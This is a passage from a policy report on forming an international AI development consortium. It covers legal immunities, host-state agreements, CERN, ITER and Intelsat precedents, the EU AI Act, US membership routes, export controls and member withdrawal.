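Supporters argue that a consortium would reduce the number of competing developers and increase the number of people who have to agree. MacAskill hopes that members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, which would give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be very valuable. Belfield argues that more people would have to agree because of the need to share evidence with allies.

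The first benefit depends on binding all other developers. Belfield's partnership would add a competitor until it absorbed the other projects. The laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would add one permanently unless American and Chinese developers agreed to stop. MacAskill's draft would bind its members, who would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 used. However, he also wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

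The second benefit is weaker if the US has most of the votes. In the example above, two worried allies could not stop a release under any rule except unanimity. A consortium might also be less competent than a good company. MacAskill lists bureaucracy as a risk, including mistakes that let an AI escape human control. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory.

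Some critics therefore consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction from inspection. They argue that governments would most likely fund a new laboratory to catch up with the leading companies, and that this would do little for safety. Merging all the leading developers would, in their view, do much more, but few governments or companies would accept it. They want governments to agree first on limits that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They think the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, and that a research laboratory would provide neither.

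Nuclear history only partly supports that order. The atomic agency opened in 1957, 11 years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belfield notes that its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The critics are right that the agency did not need to build its own reactors to inspect other people's. Inspection would still be useful if a consortium failed, and a consortium would need it to know whether outsiders were keeping to the limits. These seem good reasons to begin with inspection, especially as the same officials would probably have to negotiate both.

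A joint laboratory could also inspect models. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI might be well placed to get access to several companies' models and compare their safety. Companies would probably be more willing to open their models to a laboratory that was not training a competing one.

Leading AI developers have accepted some safety duties without a consortium. According to Belfield, 16 companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies explaining which levels of capability and risk would call for extra precautions, and what they would do at each level. These commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The allies could ask Washington to make such duties binding on American developers and to let allied experts check the results. This would cost far less than building a frontier model together.

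## Which laws would bind an intergovernmental AI laboratory?

A government can bind a private AI company by passing a law and sending inspectors. An intergovernmental laboratory is harder to bind, because its members usually agree that no single country's courts or police should control it. They set this out in a host-state agreement, a treaty between the organisation and the country where it is based, which defines its privileges, immunities and duties. Without one, the host could tax or search the laboratory and would have more power over it than the other members have. A company like Airbus has no such agreement and obeys the same laws as its competitors.

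### What CERN's agreement with Switzerland grants

The *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) sets CERN's basic terms in Switzerland. An AI laboratory with the same terms would have a good deal of freedom.

| Subject | Rule at CERN | Likely effect for an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Switzerland recognises CERN as a legal person | It could buy chips and sign contracts in its own name |
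| Premises | No Swiss official may enter without the director-general's consent | Police could not walk into the data centre |
| Archives | All documents that CERN owns or holds are inviolable | Training records, and probably weights, would be out of reach |
| Courts | Nobody can sue CERN unless its Council waives immunity | An author or an injured person could not sue |
| Property | No search, requisition, confiscation or expropriation | The host could not lawfully take the chips |
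| Taxes | No tax on CERN's buildings or movable property, but it pays charges for public services | Hardware would be cheaper |
| Staff | No Swiss tax on foreigners' salaries and no immigration limits | It could recruit worldwide |

Swiss import and export restrictions do not apply to CERN's publications. If an AI laboratory had the same exemption and its members counted released weights as publications, the host country could not use export controls to keep the weights from leaving.

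CERN's immunities exist to protect its work, not its employees. The director-general must lift an employee's immunity if it obstructs justice and lifting it would not harm CERN. Because people can't take CERN to court, it must also offer some other way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration.

Switzerland kept one broad exception, which lets it take any precautions it considers useful for its own security. If it does, it must contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests. A government would have much more reason to use such a clause if it hosted a model that could plan cyberattacks than if it hosted a particle accelerator, so the other members would want the treaty to define what counts as a threat.

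### How CERN handles inspection across a border

CERN's site lies on both sides of the Swiss-French border. Under the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), Swiss law applies on the Swiss side and French law on the French side, except where CERN's own agreements provide otherwise. A contractor working on both sides would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules on pay, working hours and safety. Since 2014, before companies bid, CERN has therefore worked out which side will have most of the work, and that country's rules cover the whole contract.

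Radiation safety was more awkward, because one connected set of machines fell under two systems of supervision. France, Switzerland and CERN replaced them with a single agreement in November 2010. The draft put to the Council by CERN (2010) sets out how it works:

1. The French and Swiss authorities certify that CERN's own safety rules protect people as well as national law would.
2. The three parties meet at least twice a year and agree on the dates and topics of inspection visits. They can add visits if circumstances require.
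3. The authorities send their observations after each visit, and CERN must respond.
4. CERN reports significant incidents to both authorities immediately.

If France or Switzerland thinks its security is at risk, it can ask CERN to suspend operations. An arbitrator settles disputes that the parties and CERN's Council cannot. The *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016) governs emergencies. If a serious accident requires immediate action, French or Swiss crews can enter CERN without waiting for permission, and a country whose security is in danger can take command.

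MacAskill's AGI project would face a similar problem, with half of its computing in the US and half elsewhere. Certification would spare it from running two different sets of safety tests on the same model. However, inspection visits like CERN's would be a weaker safeguard for AI, because a laboratory could stop a forbidden experiment and move the files in the week before inspectors arrived, whereas a badly shielded accelerator can't be hidden in that time.

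### ITER is immune but needs a licence

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the closest precedent for a laboratory that has immunity and still answers to a national regulator. Its members are the US, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. They all agreed that ITER would obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing, workers' health, the environment and protection against malicious acts.

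Article 14 of the founding treaty, reprinted as IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007), sets out ITER's duty to follow those laws. Under other articles, ITER's immunities do not reduce that duty, and its director-general is personally responsible for seeing that ITER meets it. The members normally use weighted votes when they can't agree, but a decision on anything covered by Article 14 also needs the consent of Euratom, the host, so the other members can't outvote it on safety.

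France was not a party to that treaty, so ITER signed a separate headquarters agreement with it in November 2007, which took effect five months later. Without this agreement, French courts would have had no basis for recognising the immunities, according to Grammatico-Vidal in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*. An annex published by the French Sénat allows five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, including unannounced ones, and more if the authorities find something wrong. Labour inspectors needed a further protocol to enter the site.

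### What happened when the regulator said no

France authorised the ITER reactor in 2012. The next year the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set several "hold points", stages that ITER could not begin without permission. ITER asked in February 2021 to start assembling the reactor's core. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN wrote that it could not give permission (World Nuclear News, *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*).

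ASN wanted better evidence that the concrete slab under the building could carry the load and that people would be safe from radiation. It also had doubts about welding the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will contain the fusion reaction, because their edges did not match the design. Perrier (2022), writing for ITER in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, explained that the ban covered only this welding, which is irreversible. Other work continued, and ITER lowered the first section into place in May 2022.

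ITER then found corrosion in the cooling pipes of the heat shields and had to lift the section out again, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. Much of the later delay therefore came from faulty parts rather than the regulator. If ASN had allowed the welding, the repairs might have been much harder. In its report for 2022, ASN said its inspectors had also found a poor safety culture in the handling of some manufacturing errors.

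The hold point lasted for years. At the end of 2025 ITER still needed permission to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026, according to ASNR, the regulator's successor. But in April 2026 the regulator exempted the vessel from pressure-equipment rules better suited to conventional reactors (Nuclear News (2026), *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*). By late July six of the vessel's nine sections were in place, with about 30 months of welding still ahead (Hochwarth (2026), *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*).

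An AI treaty could also put its hold points before irreversible steps. The clearest example of such a step is releasing a model's weights, and sending copies to member governments is nearly as hard to reverse. A laboratory could do most other work while it waited for approval. But a wait of several years, which a fusion project can survive, would probably leave a frontier laboratory far behind its competitors. The treaty might need to set deadlines for the regulator and provide it with enough expert staff to meet them.

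ITER's members could also rely on France's existing licensing law and experienced regulator. A treaty that requires an AI laboratory to obey its host's AI law gives outsiders only the powers in that law, and neither the US nor the EU has a statute requiring a licence to train a frontier model. The founders would have to write the hold points themselves or persuade the host to pass a licensing law first.

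### When courts set immunity aside

The main European case is *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*, which concerned ESA. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers whose employers hired them out to ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. When the work ended in 1990, they argued that German law had made them ESA employees, but the German courts accepted ESA's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 1999. An important factor for the court was whether the men had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. They did, because they could go to ESA's independent appeals board or seek compensation from the companies that had employed them.

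The Swiss Federal Tribunal used similar reasoning to uphold CERN's immunity in *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992). A group of builders had gone to arbitration against CERN, as their contract required, and then asked the court to annul the result.

Someone harmed by an AI model would usually have no contract with the laboratory and no access to a staff appeals board. A European court might therefore be less willing to accept the laboratory's immunity, unless it offered arbitration to outsiders. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to pursue their claim against the UN. That case involved a peacekeeping force under the Security Council, and a laboratory selling access to a chatbot would have a weaker claim to immunity.

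In American law, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the president grant immunity by executive order to an organisation that the US has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. The president can also limit or withdraw the immunity. Ronald Reagan, for example, gave the police organisation Interpol only some of the Act's protections in 1983, leaving out immunity from searches, and Barack Obama added the rest in 2009.

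The 1945 act gives these organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. For decades many courts gave them nearly complete immunity, because foreign governments had it in 1945. In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), people from a fishing and farming area in India sued the World Bank's private-sector lender over pollution from a power station it had helped to finance. The Supreme Court ruled that the lender had only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover many lawsuits over commercial activity.

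The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that the conduct behind their claim had mainly taken place in India and the commercial exception therefore did not apply. An AI laboratory that trained its model in the US and sold access from there would find that defence harder to use. Its founders could avoid the problem by writing fuller immunity into a treaty, since *Jam* concerned only immunity under the 1945 act.

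### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act has no general exemption for international organisations. Article 2(4) exempts them only when they use AI in law-enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, and only if they protect fundamental rights. The article refers to "international organisations falling within the scope of this Regulation", which implies that the rest of the Act can apply to them.

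How much applies depends on what the laboratory does with its model:

- **Training and internal testing** mostly fall outside the Act, because its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market.
- **Giving a copy to a member government** might also fall outside those duties, since placing a model on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are exempt in any case.
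- **Selling access or licences in the EU** would bring the laboratory under the Act, wherever it had trained the model.

A laboratory that sold access would have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The limit in MacAskill's draft treaty is 100 times higher, so the Act would presume a systemic risk from any model whose training needed the project's permission.

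These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments in 2026 kept these dates but postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

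The laboratory would keep its duties despite immunity, but the Commission might be unable to enforce them. The Commission would have more power over companies that use the model. A bank that screened job applicants with it would have its own duties under the rules for high-risk systems. If the laboratory refused to supply its model to the EU and a company built it into a product there anyway, that company would count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. It would then need information about the model's training that only the laboratory had.

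Under the Act, an organisation that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name can be the provider. MacAskill's project could therefore be the provider and have immunity, while the companies it hired would escape the duties they would have had for their own models. The founders could close this gap with an article like ITER's, or by making the contractor legally responsible as the provider.

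The contractors' staff would stay under ordinary law in other respects. As Grammatico-Vidal points out, ITER's immunities cover the organisation and its personnel and do not make its site a separate territory. Under the same rule, an OpenAI engineer working at the laboratory as a contractor could not rely on its immunities.

### Personal data and copyright

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a European company needs a legal basis to send personal data to an international organisation, just as it would to send it to a foreign country such as India. European regulators accept that the GDPR does not override an organisation's immunities, so the laboratory would probably write its own privacy rules. In July 2025 the European Patent Organisation became the first international organisation whose rules the Commission recognised as adequate, and an AI laboratory could seek the same status.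 A cloud company in the EU that stored the laboratory's data would still have to follow the GDPR.

Swiss law is more explicit. Switzerland's data-protection act does not cover personal data processed by international organisations that have immunity from its courts.

Copyright law would be harder to avoid. EU law lets research organisations copy and analyse works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners can opt out of most other data mining, and a laboratory that sold its models might not qualify for the research exception. Under the AI Act, developers who sell a model in the EU are also expected to respect opt-outs, even if they trained it elsewhere.

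A publisher that could not sue the laboratory might sue the companies running its models. In November 2025, a Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a German company could infringe copyright just by hosting the weights. Companies would then want the laboratory to promise to cover their losses, and to waive its immunity if it broke that promise.

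### Choosing a host

The three likeliest kinds of host would give outsiders different powers over the laboratory.

| | United States | EU country, such as France | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of immunity | Executive order or treaty | Host-state agreement, within the limits of EU law | Host-state agreement |
| Lawsuits over commercial activity | Often possible, unless a treaty gives fuller immunity | Possible after a waiver, or perhaps if claimants have no reasonable alternative | Same as in France |
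| Main AI law | No federal licensing statute for frontier models | EU AI Act | No general AI act; the EU's Act covers models sold in the EU |
| Who could inspect | Whoever the order or treaty admits | The European Commission and national regulators, if the laboratory's treaty admits them | Swiss authorities, on agreed terms |

The American arrangement is the quickest to change. The 1945 act protects an organisation's property from searches and its archives from inspection, but a president who wanted access to the data centre could first revoke the executive order that extends those protections to the laboratory. A treaty would make that harder to justify legally, but the chips would still be on American territory. Switzerland, by contrast, can end its agreement with CERN only after talks on revising it have failed, and must then give two years' notice.

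France has recent experience with both kinds of arrangement, since it hosts ITER and part of CERN. *Ordonnance 2022-533* (2022) also gives its government a general power to grant privileges to international organisations that settle there. But France alone could not excuse a laboratory from EU regulations, so the EU might have to join the treaty, as Euratom did for ITER. If the Commission also had the tie-breaking vote that Petropoulos and colleagues suggest, it would supervise a laboratory it helped to run, and the other members might prefer an independent inspector.

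Switzerland would suit members that did not trust one another to host. In 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adjust existing laws instead of copying the EU's AI Act, so the laboratory would face fewer rules on site. The founders would have to write their own rules and ask the Swiss authorities, or inspectors from several member countries, to check that the laboratory followed them. The AI Act would still apply if the model were sold in the EU, so a Swiss site would mainly change who had the right to enter the laboratory.

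## How could the United States legally join?

A president could bring the United States into an AI consortium by sending the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, getting both houses of Congress to approve it by law, or signing it on the president's own authority. A federal agency could also make a narrower agreement under powers it already has. All four routes can bind the US under international law, but they differ in how quickly the US can join, who controls the money and what the agreement can require of American companies.

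| Route | Who must approve | Example | Time taken | Leaving under the agreement's own terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Finland and Sweden joining NATO, 2022 | A month from signature to the Senate's vote | One year's notice |
| Act of Congress | Both houses; usually 60 senators to end debate | Intelsat, 1964 | Two years from the act to the agreement | Three months' notice |
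| Act of Congress | As above | ITER, the fusion project, 2006 | Two years from the act to entry into force | Not in the first ten years |
| Executive agreement | The president | International Space Station, 1998 | Three years from signature to entry into force | One year's notice |
| Agency agreement | The agency, with State Department clearance | CERN, 2015 | In force on signature, after a long clearance | Six months' notice before each five-year term ends |

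### Treaty or act of Congress?

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept before ratifying. Approval can be quick when nearly all senators agree, as they did on admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, but the US did not ratify the Genocide Convention until 1988, 40 years after the United Nations adopted it.

More than 90% of American international agreements are made without the Senate vote that treaties require, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). No court has settled which agreements must be treaties. The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing the form of an agreement, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the need for new laws, the preference of Congress and the need for speed. For an AI consortium, the risk would favour a treaty, but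 the need for speed would favour a simpler form of agreement.

The president might not be free to choose how the United States joins, because a 1961 law generally bars the government from agreeing to limit American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. The ban on outside training runs in MacAskill's draft treaty might well count as such a limit if it applied to the Pentagon.

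A 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union may be the best precedent for an interim AI agreement. It limited nuclear missiles for five years while the two sides negotiated permanent terms. Both houses of Congress approved it about four months after President Nixon signed it, so it did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

Congress can also approve an agreement in advance. *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) traces the president's authority to negotiate Intelsat's agreements to the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Congress had set the goal of a global system and left most of the terms to the negotiators. The interim agreement could therefore take effect on the day the US signed it, without another vote.

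Congress was more specific about ITER. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 authorised the US to take part, but required that American companies make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts. It also barred the US from paying for cost overruns on parts made in other member countries. An AI act could likewise authorise US membership with conditions. The allies would know Congress had already approved the project, but would have less room to bargain over the conditions.

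### What a president could promise alone

The US treated the 1998 space station agreement as an executive agreement and did not send it to the Senate. Fifteen governments signed it in January, and the first part of the station went into orbit that November. The agreement did not formally take effect until March 2001, but the partners arranged to apply it in the meantime as far as their own laws allowed. Congress had already been paying for the station for over a decade when the agreement was signed, so the agreement is weak evidence that a president could start such a project without Congress.

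The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are more likely to uphold an agreement the president makes on sole authority if Congress supports it or stays silent. If Congress objects and the president's constitutional power is unclear, the outcome in court is uncertain.

An executive agreement would be enough to share test results or let allied researchers use government computers, where existing law allows it. But MacAskill's draft would also stop OpenAI or Google from training frontier models outside the consortium. That rule would almost certainly need an act of Congress, so the president could not put it into effect just by signing the agreement.

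### How the US paid for parts of CERN's collider

The US was not a member of CERN, but in December 1997 the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider (CERN, 1997). They paid mostly in equipment, with $200 million for the accelerator and $331 million for two of its detectors. American national laboratories would use $110 million of the accelerator money to design and make components, and American companies would receive the other $90 million.

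Congress did not have to approve the agreement itself. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists its legal basis as general laws on what the two agencies may do. But the agencies still needed Congress to provide the money, and some members were angry that Europe had not done more for an American collider that Congress cancelled in 1993. Joe Barton, whose Texas district contained the collider's abandoned tunnel, vowed to block all the funding until CERN agreed on how countries would build the next collider.

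The chairman of the House Science Committee also objected, and negotiators revised the draft. The final agreement capped the American contribution at about 10% of the total cost, according to the American Institute of Physics in *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement* (1997). CERN would pay for any overruns, according to the institute's *Outlook on LHC Agreement* (1997).

A broader agreement followed in 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Co-operation Agreement concerning Scientific and Technical Co-operation in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2015) makes all work depend on available funds and allows only non-military use of the results. Each side owns what its staff invent, and the two sides share ownership of joint inventions. They must settle most disputes by talking to each other, without an outside court or arbitrator. The agreement renews automatically every five years unless a party gives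 notice, but the department's online database now lists it as expired, without an explanation.

The details are in lower layers of documents, which Patwa (2024), in *Overview of Cooperation Agreements between CERN and the United States*, describes:

1. A general agreement sets the legal terms, including ownership of inventions.
2. A protocol covers one subject, such as accelerators.
3. An addendum sets out a particular project and what each side will contribute. Two of these promised up to $275 million for upgrading the collider and $410 million for upgrading its detectors.
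4. Non-binding memoranda between laboratories cover technical details.

The State Department normally has to authorise the first two layers, which takes a long time. Even a memorandum from one national laboratory needs at least four or five weeks of review.

Under a similar agreement, the US could give an AI consortium chips, safety testers or time on government supercomputers. The US would probably get access to research and perhaps an observer's seat, but no vote. This would suit a consortium led by middle powers better than one led by the US, partly because the agreement would be too small for a US-led project. In the earlier example of six countries building a $100 billion cluster, the US would pay $60 billion, but the Energy Department's science office has a budget of about $8 billion a year.

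### COMSAT, a private company with a public task

Forethought reports that before Congress created COMSAT, the company that represented the US in Intelsat, officials disagreed about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation for public ownership to be slow. The State Department wanted to handle the foreign negotiations itself, and the Justice Department worried about a monopoly. The compromise was a company with private shareholders and public supervision, which also required legislation.

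The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* set these rules:

- **Shares.** Half were reserved for telephone and telegraph carriers that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had approved. Anyone else could own up to 10%. Foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares outside the carriers' half, or about 10% of the company if the carriers bought their full half.
- **Directors.** All 15 had to be American citizens. The carriers elected six and the other shareholders six, while the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates.
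- **Foreign policy.** COMSAT had to tell the State Department about its foreign business negotiations, and the department advised it on foreign policy.
- **Competition.** COMSAT had to obey antitrust law, buy equipment competitively and serve all approved carriers on fair terms. The attorney general could take it to court if it broke the act.

COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, more than enough to pay the $122 million American share of Intelsat's planned cost.

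The voting limit mattered because AT&T bought about 29% of COMSAT, more than half of the carriers' portion. Without the limit, AT&T might have chosen most of the carriers' directors. It also had a conflict of interest, since it owned undersea cables that competed with COMSAT's satellites. The FCC responded by requiring AT&T to start using one satellite circuit for every new cable circuit, according to Rein and Frank.

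### What would a COMSAT for AI need?

An AI version could raise far more money than an agency. The American share of $60 billion would be about 9% of what Winter-Levy estimates the biggest US technology companies are spending on compute this year. But Congress would have to settle several questions that were simpler in 1962.

An AI act would first have to define which companies could buy the reserved shares. In 1962 these were easy to identify because the FCC already regulated telephone carriers. An AI act might reserve half the stock for companies that have trained a model above a certain size or that own large data centres. Some of these companies own stakes in others, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI. The 1962 act applied its voting limit to a carrier's subsidiaries and affiliates as well. An AI act would need a similar rule and would have to define how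 large a stake makes two companies affiliates.

The act would also have to specify who controls the company's votes in the consortium. The president's three appointees were a small minority on COMSAT's board. Government influence came mainly from the president's power to supervise COMSAT's foreign relationships. Lyndon Johnson passed this power to the secretary of state in January 1965, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 11191*. The act that created COMSAT did not specify what would happen if the company ignored the State Department's advice, except that the attorney general could go to court.

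That would be too vague for a vote on releasing a dangerous model, because shareholders might want to release it before the government has finished testing. Congress could let the board decide on prices and purchases but require it to follow written government instructions on safety, model weights and new members. The allies would want to know about this arrangement before signing, because Intelsat's interim agreement left relations between a government and its company to that country's own law.

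Developers would have conflicts of interest too. A company that sold its own models could use its directors to slow the joint model or learn about it. If the company also bid to build the joint model, its directors would help choose the winner. COMSAT is a poor precedent here, because it represented the US on Intelsat's committee while managing the satellite system for a fee. An AI act could bar a bidder's directors from decisions on its bid and keep technical details from competitors' directors.

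Antitrust law would be another problem, because American developers that met to agree on release dates or chip purchases could be sued for restricting competition. The Defense Production Act offers a defence to companies that follow a voluntary agreement the government has approved and supervises. Another law reduces the damages that registered joint ventures might have to pay, but it covers joint production only if the main facilities are in the US. Half of the computing for MacAskill's project would be abroad, so the law might not cover it if training counts as production. The safest solution would be a specific exemption in the AI act, limited to work for the consortium.

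The government could also hold shares itself. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government instead received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Neither deal needed a new act of Congress.

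If the purpose was to control safety decisions, a golden share would suit an AI company better than an ordinary stake like the one in Intel. With an ordinary stake, the government would profit from models that it might also have to keep off the market.

### Congress would still control the money

Whichever route the US uses to join, the Constitution lets the government spend money only if Congress has appropriated it by law. Congress normally does this one year at a time. The space station and CERN agreements both make each partner's financial duties subject to that partner's funding procedures.

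Congress has cut, or nearly cut, funding for international projects to which the US had already committed. In June 1993 the House came within one vote of cancelling the space station, although the US had already signed an agreement with Europe, Japan and Canada to build it. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect, Congress provided only about $11 million of the $160 million requested for ITER.

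A similar cut could cause an AI consortium to lose its place in the queue for chips. Congress could reduce this risk by approving several years of funding at once, as it did in 2022 with about $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. A company like COMSAT would depend less on annual funding, but its investors would expect a return.

### Sharing weights and technical data

Joining a consortium would not automatically allow the US to send it technology. American arms-export rules count international organisations as foreign, even those the US belongs to. Forethought notes that these rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. An AI consortium would have the same difficulty if it wanted to use American military research or adapt a model for weapons.

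The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. Its rules can count showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as exporting it. A British engineer working at a data centre in Texas might therefore need a licence to see how the joint model was trained.

In January 2025 the department announced a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including all eight of MacAskill's proposed partners for the US. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule. It can still impose new controls quickly, sometimes by writing to individual companies. An ally that had paid for a model could then need permission to receive the weights.

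The closest precedent for a broad exemption comes from AUKUS, the 2021 defence pact between Australia, Britain and the US. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange many military goods and technical data without individual American licences. But the exemption took three years and an act of Congress. The State Department first had to find that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to those of the US, and Australia tightened its law to qualify. The exemption excludes a long list of sensitive items, including much missile technology.

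An AI exemption on the same terms would probably come too late if negotiations began only after the consortium had started training. It could also exclude the most capable models, which are the main reason to join. Congress could instead exempt named sites and screened staff in the act that approves the consortium. The other members would need similar laws, since the US would not want a partner to pass on the model weights. Japan and Germany might take longer than Britain and Australia, which already had this arrangement for defence technology.

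### How a later government could undo the commitment

A later Congress can override a treaty or an earlier act. The US may then be breaking its promise under international law, but American courts will follow the newer statute. The 1962 satellite act explicitly reserved Congress's right to repeal it. Several of its main provisions, including the president's duty to arrange for foreign participation, lapsed in March 2000, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

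The US can also weaken a commitment without leaving. During the 1980s it stopped limiting the number of undersea cables and dropped the rule that made AT&T use satellites. Intelsat kept its treaty but lost much of its protection from competition. The US could similarly remain in an AI consortium while allowing its companies to build stronger models outside it.

Courts can enforce a promise if Congress writes it into law. In 1988 a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's approval of a cheaper satellite link between the US and Jamaica. As Rein and Frank explain, the court found that American law and the Intelsat agreement were meant to protect Intelsat from price competition. An ally might get similar help from an American court if the AI act stated clearly what the government had to do and who could sue.

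Congressional approval has not stopped presidents from leaving international organisations. In January 2026 the US left the World Health Organization, which it had joined under a joint resolution of Congress in 1948. The same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president needs permission to end a treaty. In 1979 it dismissed a challenge to Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan.

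In December 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the support of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested it in court. The allies could ask for the same clause in an AI act, but they would also need guaranteed funding and export permissions, because a president who could not leave the consortium might still refuse to send it the model weights.

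## What happens when a member leaves or is shut out?

Governments seldom expel a partner from a joint project. More often they withhold the project's most sensitive parts from that partner, or let an agreement run out. The partner may then have a clear right to leave but no clear right to use what it paid for.

### The rules on leaving

A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, both under the 1964 terms in the UK Foreign Office's reprint and under the permanent treaty that JAXA hosts. A member of CERN or ESA must stay until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so leaving takes between one and two years.

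| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, from 1973 | CERN | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | Any time | Any time | After the convention's first seven years | After the convention's first six years |
| Continuing debts | Sums already due, plus a share of future costs from signed contracts | A share of commitments authorised before the notice | Contributions until exit, which a programme's minimum period can delay | A share of payments under contracts already approved |
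| Grounds for removal | Non-payment | Non-payment or another breach | Any breach | Any breach |
| Vote needed to remove a government | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | A decision of the Assembly, where each government had one vote | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members |

Under Intelsat's permanent treaty, a member lost its votes and stopped taking on new debts on the day its withdrawal notice arrived. It therefore could not vote to spend the other members' money while leaving, and they could not bill it for new projects. An AI consortium could easily adopt the same rule.

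Intelsat's 1964 rule on removing members could not be used against the US, because no removal could pass without US votes. At CERN or ESA, two-thirds of the members could remove even the biggest contributor.

An expelled member of ESA leaves on the same terms as one that resigns, and keeps the rights it has already acquired. In an AI consortium with that rule, a government expelled for misusing a model could keep its licence to use that model. The founders would need to drop the provision that lets expelled members keep their rights.

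CERN's and ESA's conventions do not provide for refunds to former members. If either organisation closed with money left over, the surplus would go to the countries that were still members, and a country that had already left would get nothing. Intelsat's investors had something closer to shares. The Operating Agreement, in the text published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, set each investor's financial interest at its investment share multiplied by the value of the system.

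A few countries have used these exits. A United Nations treaty record shows that the government in Taiwan, which then held China's place in Intelsat, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December. Spain left CERN at the end of the 1960s and rejoined in 1983.

### Shut out without being expelled

Britain lost access to part of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, because it chose to leave the EU. Galileo has an open signal, which any phone can use, and an encrypted signal, which is harder to jam or fake and is meant for governments and armed forces. In 2011, EU members, including Britain, adopted rules that require a country outside the EU to have special agreements to use the encrypted signal.

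Security contracts were the first work Britain lost on Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. In 2018, while Britain was still a member of the EU, the European Commission began excluding British companies from sensitive work that would continue after Britain left. It also moved a backup security centre from Swanwick in England to Spain. The EU was willing to discuss letting British forces use the encrypted signal, but would not let British companies and officials help build and check its security. Britain decided that its armed forces could not depend on a system they had no way to inspect.

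Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo and got none of it back. In 2018 it set aside £92 million to plan its own satellite navigation system, which officials expected to cost £3–5 billion, but it abandoned the plan in September 2020. Britain did better at the European Investment Bank, where it had owned part of the capital. The bank agreed to return, over 12 years, the €3.5 billion Britain had paid in, but without a share of the accumulated profits.

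Structured access to an AI model could lead to the same quarrel. The consortium might let a former member use the model through a service but not examine its weights or safety tests, and the former member's defence ministry might then refuse to rely on the model.

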